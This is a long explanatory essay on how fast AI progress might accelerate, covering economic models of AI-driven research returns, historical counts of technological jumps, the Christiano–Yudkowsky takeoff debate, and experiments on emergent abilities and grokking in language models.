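Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. They cite Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors required an ever larger research effort, which implies that b in the growth equation is clearly above zero.

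That rules out an explosion with a fixed number of researchers, but not one driven by AI, because the number of AI researchers grows as the software improves. An AI-driven explosion depends on whether a is larger than b, or equivalently whether the ratio a/b, known as the return to research, is larger than 1. This ratio is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above 1, each improvement supplies more than enough extra labour to produce the next.

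Tom Davidson co-wrote much of the recent work on this ratio, including the 2025 Forethought report on software intelligence explosions with Daniel Eth and further estimates with Thomas Houlden the same year. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, while Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these estimates and adds a new one. The last column below gives the growth equation's result for each central estimate, assuming the first doubling takes six months and *a* = 1.

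| Source | Basis | Return to research | Range | S infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 | 15 months at the top of the range |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 4.6 years |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.8 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 3.8 years |
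| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 11 years |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Even with a return above 1, an explosion may take years to become dramatic, and a lower value of a would make it slower still. The estimates also come from periods in which researchers had more computing power every year. Some of the progress attributed to research effort may be due to the added computing power, in which case the return with a fixed number of computers is lower than estimated.

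### Capability and efficiency

In the basic equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same assumption makes many copies of a weak AI system equivalent to one strong system.

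Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, all of which have to be done. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of the tasks it can perform at all, or in efficiency, which is the amount of work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency. The model holds the number of people and computers fixed.

If AI can do 80 per cent of the tasks and only its efficiency improves, those tasks come to need almost no resources, but a fixed number of people must still do the other 20 per cent. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, research output can never exceed five times what the people would produce alone. If doing more of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another, the limit is higher, at about 62 times the human-only output for the degree of flexibility that Tadepalli assumes.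 That degree of flexibility comes from a general model of AI and economic growth, because nobody has measured it for AI research.

If only capability improves, AI might come to perform 99 per cent of the tasks, but the same computers would be spread over more of them, leaving less machine labour for each. Progress would still be limited, because the total workforce would not have grown while ideas kept getting harder to find. In the long run the slower of the two kinds of improvement determines the pace, so a self-sustaining acceleration requires the return on each to be above 1.

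Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by comparing two historical trends. The efficiency of AI software grew about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives a return of 1.07. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four earlier measurements, and the result depends heavily on which of them you trust.

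| What the researchers measured | Yearly gain | Weight | Return it would imply alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

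Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to computing power. He assumes that a system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each time the horizon doubles, AI automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The resulting return on capability is 3.45.

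This second figure is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. The estimate of how much work each doubling automates relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks. Still, Tadepalli's most pessimistic value for the distribution of task lengths would, on its own, lower the return only to about 1.4.

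Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range based on the published evidence. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1. Efficiency alone fell short in 37 per cent, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it reflects the chosen ranges. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

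The model leaves out two things that could matter a great deal. In it, AI never automates research completely, so the model cannot show what would happen if it did. It also treats AI with better research judgement than any person, on which the AI Futures Project's forecasts partly rely, only as a gain in efficiency.

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Tadepalli's condition concerns where growth leads if recent trends continue. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would already accelerate without more people or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

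They estimate a return to research of 1, close to Tadepalli's 1.07, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Judging by past models, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To produce the next doubling, those 4.5 points have to double the research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15 per cent.

The actual figure appears to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8. Studies at the start of that period had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all, but by the end Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, and add that research effort rises by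 less than staff productivity because research also needs computing power. They conclude that the loop is not self-sustaining at present.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold and also came from the last eight points, it would be 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be increasing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

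Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, the total falls by half, so efficiency only doubles. Progress speeds up while AI improves the first process, then stalls unless AI learns to improve the second. They call this a growth spurt, and from outside, its beginning would look much like the start of an intelligence explosion.

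A METR test gives some support to this picture. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while the returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive.

Even a lasting acceleration might not bring machines to human level. The loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, and these tend to be abilities whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Software could improve faster and faster while progress stayed slow in work whose quality is hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover methods that help in every kind of work.

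### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

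A shortage of computing power matters less if extra researchers can make up for it. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, researchers and computing power are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers alone add nothing. Above 1, extra researchers can largely replace the missing computers. Tadepalli reports two conflicting estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. The elasticity is 2.58 when all research computing is counted, but −0.10, effectively zero, when only experiments at the scale of the largest models are counted. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models.

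There is evidence that they often don't. Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for improvements that work equally well at any size. The very low fourth estimate in Tadepalli's average comes from this result. If the pattern holds, AI researchers with a fixed number of computers could not repeat most of the past gains.

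Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but explain it differently. Researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because computing power was growing so fast. If the supply of computing power were fixed, they or their AI successors would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has yet tested how much room there is for such improvements.

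Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental computing, which Tadepalli describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Counting it as a research input would raise the paper's estimate of annual growth in total inputs from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold. The return on efficiency would then fall from 1.07 to 0.80, well short of the level required for self-sustaining acceleration.

The supply of computers need not stay fixed. In a 2026 working paper, Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors analysed a wider set of loops, in which better AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more computing power. Loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together. Cunningham and colleagues use this framework and note that the effect already operates within AI companies, whose growing revenue pays for chips. But they expect the wider economic loops to be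 slower than the software loop, so an acceleration that depends on them would probably leave more time to react. It could also stop if the economy, or public tolerance of new data centres, did not grow fast enough to support it.

### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects the whole approach because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. Systems designed to improve themselves have made modest gains over one or two cycles and then stopped. People, not models, devised the major new designs of 2023 to 2025. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025.

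The last comparison is weak because a test score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as systems approach that limit. El Louadi also presents a graph of smooth progress with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated its main line from the growth of computing power, not from measured performance. The formula he used always yields a smooth curve, so the graph could not have shown an acceleration even if there had been one.

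Rising costs are better evidence, but they show only that ideas are getting harder to find, which the models already include by setting b above zero. They don't show whether a is larger. El Louadi is right that no self-sustaining acceleration has occurred, and Cunningham and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the present. But he goes too far in treating this as a refutation, because AI did almost none of the research on AI for most of the sixty years, so the loop that Good described was not yet running. AI companies have also kept adding staff and computers, which makes it hard to tell how much of their progress would continue without these additions.

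## How often technologies and species have jumped

The models of AI research depend on quantities that nobody has measured well. Another way to judge the likelihood of a sharp turn is to count how often other kinds of progress have jumped. If jumps are rare, anyone who predicts one for AI needs a special reason.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The main count of jumps in technology is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts kept extending until 2020. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

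AI Impacts drew these trends from about ninety suggestions of abrupt change, so they are not a random sample. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected the suggestions by asking readers and friends, posting questions on Facebook and Quora, and searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. Discover magazine reported that it also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The researchers then looked for related measures with a usable historical record. About fifty of the suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

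They measured each jump as the number of years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, minus the years that had passed since the previous record, so catching up after a long pause did not count as a jump. They recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". Some trends were so noisy or had so few data points that a departure from them meant little, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend.

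Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a good worked example. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose from about 4 kelvins in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 kelvins a year. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93 kelvins. At the earlier rate, that gain of 58 kelvins would have taken about 141 years. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives a jump of 140 years.

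The size of the jump in years depends heavily on the rate of progress by which the gain is divided. From 1986 onwards, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 5.7 kelvins a year, and at that rate the same gain would be a jump of only nine years, too small to count. The leap began a faster trend, but it was still a surprise, because physicists in 1987 could not have known the new rate and the accepted theory had seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins.

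### The ten clear cases

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Twelve had large jumps that clearly broke with the earlier trend, and ten events account for all of those jumps.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
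| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
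| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| High-temperature superconductor | 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from technologies that had improved gradually. Katja Grace (2020) gives the example of transatlantic flight in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But no aeroplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919. By then, after sixteen years of steady improvement, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped all at once.

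Missiles followed the same pattern. An unpowered projectile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to cross faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. AI might cross a similar threshold if it improves steadily at a job that people will not give it until it makes few enough mistakes.

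Nuclear weapons are a different case, because they drew on a new source of energy. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace adds that a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, that people understood the possibility late, and that the United States then spent the equivalent of $23 billion on it. Even so, she found no clear jump in how much explosive power a given sum could buy.

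The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun show that a record can jump without much practical benefit. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The gun fired small shells too inaccurately to hit anything smaller than a city. Jumps were most common in features such as a ship's size, which are desirable but not the product's main purpose. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends came close to measuring what a product was for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none of them had a large jump. This suggests that progress is smoother in whatever people are trying hardest to improve, although six trends is a small sample.

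Only two of the trends concern AI, and neither jumped by ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest began the rise of deep learning, was also just a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend is a weak basis for comparison because the contest had only two years of earlier results.

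Sharp changes in growth rate were about as common as jumps. Grace counted 15 trends with such changes, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect continued fast progress rather than a return to the old rate. A change in growth rate can also matter more than a jump. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104, but the data show no clear jump.

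### What the selection does to the result

About a third of the trends had a large, clear jump. Because the researchers searched for abrupt change, they treat this figure as at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. The bias may be smaller than it looks, since Grace reports that many of the suggested cases were smooth and that jumps appeared where nobody had been looking. She came to think that jumps are more common than she had believed.

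How rare jumps seem also depends on whether they are measured against years or against progress. The average trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, clear jump each year, or about 3 per cent over thirty years. But that average includes long ancient periods with very little data, and most of the jumps happened after 1800. About 14 per cent of the average trend's total progress came from such jumps. This figure is more useful for judging whether the last stretch before human level will arrive all at once, because that stretch is measured in progress rather than years.

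In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, but considers the question open.

### Christiano's case for continuity

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that progress should usually be gradual. A worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an effect, so weaker systems should transform the world before human-level ones exist. He thinks this reasoning has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

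Christiano answers several arguments for a sudden leap by pointing to a smaller step that would probably come first. If a very capable AI could improve itself, a slightly less capable one could do so earlier, though more slowly. If a company could get a leap by enlarging a trained model, somebody will probably have trained a smaller model first.

The transatlantic flight shows where the argument can fail. Worse aeroplanes came first, but one that could fly only 1,500 miles was useless for crossing the ocean. Christiano's second premise, that the worse version is almost as valuable, holds when partial success is useful. It holds for much office work, because a person can check and finish what a machine has begun. It is less clear that the premise holds for research that is useful only if every step is right.

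Christiano proposed a test of the disagreement based on world output, the total value of what the world economy produces. He predicts that output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, as Scott Alexander quotes him in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", but it would be much faster than recent growth. World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 years, whereas doubling it in four years takes 19 per cent a year.

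A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, shows how the criterion works. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI's output, which triples every year, adds to theirs. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 units to 300, raising the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced only about 1 unit, so the total had already risen from 101 to 200. A little growth in human output would make that earlier rise a full doubling, so the four-year doubling comes first and the takeoff is slow.

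Now suppose AI's output grows tenfold each year. The total first doubles within a year when AI goes from 12.5 units to 125. The total had grown by only an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. But AI's output grows at a constant rate in both cases, without a jump. Christiano's criterion therefore measures how quickly the economy changes, and a smooth improvement in AI can fail it.

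Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third, then raised it to between 40 and 50 per cent in a later comment.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent in this debate, argues from human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and very similar in structure, but people have built cities and travelled to the Moon. Evolution had been producing larger brains for hundreds of millions of years without any comparable result. A modest further change in the brain thus brought an enormous increase in power. *MIRI conversations: technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises the inference that intelligence may have some "secret sauce", and that whoever finds it can then advance very quickly.

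Yudkowsky had developed the argument at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper is about the return a mind gets from reinvesting its gains in intelligence in becoming more intelligent, which is close to the return to research in the later economic models. He argued that human ancestors kept gaining in ability under fairly steady pressure from natural selection. If each gain had been much harder to achieve than the last, progress should have slowed, and he saw no sign that it had. On this view, returns did not diminish sharply, at least between the chimpanzee level and the human one.

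Christiano considers the jump from chimpanzees to humans the best argument for a fast takeoff but still a weak one, because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to do science was largely a side effect. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for that ability. AI companies, in contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can, so Christiano expects the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee to be very different from a real one, and very valuable.

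This reply fits the AI Impacts finding that features jump more often than measures of a product's main purpose. How far the reply applies to AI depends on what developers select for. They work directly on some abilities, such as programming, and by Christiano's reasoning these should improve smoothly. But developers first train language models to predict text, and many of the models' abilities are by-products of that training, much as science was a by-product of evolution. Controlled experiments have since examined whether such abilities really appear suddenly.

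The human case also has a selection problem. Only a species that had made such a leap could ask how common leaps are, so the record was certain to include one. The human case shows that a leap in ability is possible, but not how often to expect one.

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for near-term events on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Christiano initially gave it less than 4 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about four, the ratio of the two probabilities. But Google DeepMind's entry had missed gold by one point the year before, and Christiano's argument implies that a slightly worse system should come first.

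### Growth modes

Hanson, who had criticised Moravec's forecasts, looks for sharp turns in the economy as a whole. He divides economic history into a few growth modes: foraging, farming and industry. Output grew at a roughly constant rate within each mode, and far faster in each new mode than in the one before. The transitions were short compared with the economy's previous doubling time. Hanson thinks machine intelligence could cause the next transition.

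Hanson still disagreed with Yudkowsky that a single AI project would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and Christiano's case for continuity builds partly on Hanson's arguments. Growth can change pace abruptly even when thousands of firms each make ordinary progress.

The same history can also be read as having no sharp transitions. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve. The industrial revolution lies on that curve, although it looks sudden on a scale of millennia. A single accelerating curve suggests that growth will speed up again without a break, whereas a history of separate growth modes suggests a long steady period and then an abrupt change.

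Early economic data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated suddenly or gradually. AI Impacts applied Christiano's criterion to historical estimates of world output and found that output grew by $0.6 billion in the last 15,000 years of one early period. Doubling would have required growth of $1.8 billion, which would take 45,000 years at a constant yearly gain. It would take less time if growth was already speeding up, but nobody knows whether it was.

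### Which history applies

Large jumps are uncommon among technologies. There have been only a few transitions between growth modes, all of them sharp on Hanson's reading. The origin of human intelligence is a single case, and it was a leap. AI plausibly belongs to all three groups, and the past does not determine which one to use as the comparison. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and in practice the person making the argument chooses the class.

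People can draw opposite lessons from even a single event. In the discussion under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer argued that physics alone did not make nuclear weapons sudden, since the progress required included scaling up uranium and plutonium production. A reader objected that people can always find such patterns if they choose the measure and period to suit their story.

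In *Making AI Inevitable*, Georgetown political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) extend this criticism to the whole debate. They argue that people disagree about the future of AI mainly because they make different assumptions about how much history is relevant and what shape progress takes, and that data cannot settle which assumptions are right. Their main example is the long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book. Modis raises the usual S-curve objection, and Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

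People have made wrong forecasts with both kinds of curve. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated a general law of acceleration from the growth of coal output, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis made the opposite mistake. He fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but internet use in the United States is now about 92 per cent and still rising.

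These failures also count against the strongest version of Fisher and Severini's thesis. Later data showed that Adams and Modis were wrong about facts, so evidence can at least rule out particular curves. It helps much less in choosing the right comparison for something that has not happened before.

*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a steady line on a graph often continues for another year or two. But even with the right curve, it is hard to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a given height. In 1918 a graph of aeroplane range would have helped to predict the first Atlantic crossing because everyone knew how wide the ocean was, but nobody knows the corresponding distance for human-level AI.

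## Controlled experiments on sudden abilities and research speed

Researchers can build many versions of an AI system at different sizes and compare them, which nobody can do with steamships or species. These comparisons test whether abilities appear suddenly. Other experiments time people working with and without AI to test whether it already speeds up the kind of work that produces better AI.

### Abilities that appear with size

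Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls smoothly with more computing power, a trend researchers have followed over more than seven orders of magnitude. But nobody can tell from the loss alone whether a model can do arithmetic.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Their examples come from models that are now outdated. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in several sizes, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until its training used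 about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. Four- and five-digit numbers took about 13 times as much training.

In another test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computation, later succeeded without the changes they had proposed. Anyone extrapolating from GPT-3's flat scores would have expected PaLM to fail too.

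### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, succeeds with probability p^10.

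| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 points to the score in the last column. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.99, a smaller improvement, adds almost 80 points. To a researcher who looks only at the last column, the model seems to gain the ability to do the task rather abruptly.

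Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that answers 0.1 per cent of questions correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. Gaps between model sizes have the same effect. The largest of the four GPT-3 models available to Schaeffer and his co-authors had 26 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the next largest, so even a smooth curve could look like a step.

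Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they re-marked the same answers by counting the wrong tokens in each, the jump turned into steady improvement. When they used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original strict marking. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two scoring rules that gave either full marks or none accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. They also chose scoring rules that created apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any.

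The formula also explains why GPT-3 learned to add longer numbers later, because a longer answer has more digits to get wrong. The formula wrongly assumes that errors are independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge, but the measured scores still fell with answer length roughly as predicted.

### Thresholds that survive better scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on tasks that require only choosing between options, not getting a chain of steps right.

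Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested such tasks directly. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and gave them 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Scores improved from the start on eight sets. On the other four, made up of harder exam questions and mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the threshold also appeared in a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct option. A second continuous measure started to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this does not always mean better performance on the task.

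Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, likewise found thresholds on two standard tests when they measured probabilities. The scoring rule therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all.

In these two studies, however, a model's score climbs gradually as its loss falls past the threshold, rather than jumping. Snell and his co-authors represent this pattern as a flat line followed by a slope. Someone watching the flat part cannot tell when it will end, but still has some time to react once the climb begins.

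The pattern fits Christiano's view of what should improve smoothly, because developers train for low loss and the ability to do word problems is a by-product.

Luck also plays a part. Training starts from random settings, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studies runs that differ only in these settings. It reports that around the size at which an ability appears, the runs split into two clusters.

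The models fall into two clusters, one that has learned the concept and one that has not, even though they are all the same size. The average over many runs can therefore rise smoothly with size while each model either has the ability or lacks it. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so it sees only one of the possible outcomes. Repeating that training many times costs too much, so the experiments used toy models and partly reset language models, and the evidence for the largest models is indirect.

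### When the task itself is all or nothing

A jump in scores that comes from strict marking can still matter. A proof with one false step does not prove its conclusion, and a program with one wrong instruction may not run. Snell and colleagues point out that the measure people care about in practice is often discontinuous. The table shows an invented system whose error rate per step halves every year.

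| Year | Errors per step | 10-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 94% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 97% | 73% |

For someone who needs 100-step tasks done, the system is useless in year 1 but completes more than half of them by year 4, even though its error rate falls at the same pace throughout. Aircraft likewise improved steadily before the first Atlantic flight, but were no use for the crossing until they passed a threshold. An observer could have predicted the system's sudden turn by tracking errors per step, but would have had little warning from finished tasks alone. On the same assumptions, halving the error rate roughly doubles the system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

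The turn is much less sudden if a person can repair the mistakes. A 100-step task needs about five repairs in year 1 and fewer than one in year 4, so the system saves some labour early and more each year. How sudden the change feels depends on whether anyone can check the steps and whether checking takes less effort than doing the work.

### Delayed learning within a single training run

Sudden gains also occur while a single network is training. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does no better than chance on new ones. Much later, with no change in the data, it begins to get the new ones right. Researchers usually study this in tiny networks that learn modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock face.

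*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends looking for continuous progress inside a network before concluding from flat scores that learning has stopped. In a convincing case of grokking, the network first fits its training data, then builds up hidden structure, and improves on new examples only once that structure affects its output. This improvement looks sudden because the earlier steps do not show up in the score.

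Overall progress can be steady even when many single skills improve abruptly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes a method that groups pieces of text by how a model's predictions for them improve during training. Many groups improve abruptly, but at different times, so the average loss falls smoothly. A sharp turn in overall progress would require many of these gains to coincide, or one to matter far more than the rest.

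### Predicting a jump before it happens

Snell and his co-authors looked for a way to predict a threshold using only models that had not reached it. They found that fine-tuning, which is extra training on a task, moved the threshold to weaker models, and that more training examples moved it further. By repeating this with different numbers of examples, they could extrapolate back to the handful in an ordinary prompt and estimate when models would manage the task without special training.

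They checked the method on four standard tests that stronger models had already begun to pass. In the best cases, it worked for models with up to four times as much training computation. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give for hardware and spending, that is about one year's notice, or about seven months if better algorithms are included. The method also requires someone to have thought of the ability in advance and to have examples of it.

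*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports a signal that appears before a network starts to generalise. But the networks had only about 290,000 parameters and learned arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers return to 0 after 96. The signal takes a lot of computation to measure, and whether it also appears in large language models is unknown. *From Approximation to Emergence* still lists as an open question how to use the task and the network's design to predict how long generalisation will be delayed.

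Explanations of what happens inside a network need similar caution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives an example. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of how small networks learn a family of simple mathematical operations. Others found it incomplete in 2024 and offered an alternative, and a third group showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. If networks this small are so hard to explain, researchers are unlikely to be able to use signs of hidden progress in a large model to predict reliably when an ability will appear any time soon.

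### Timing developers with and without AI

The models of AI improving AI depend heavily on how much AI raises research output. Programming is a large part of AI research and one of the easier parts to test. A randomised trial assigns AI to people or tasks by chance, so if average times differ by too much to be luck, the difference can be attributed to AI.

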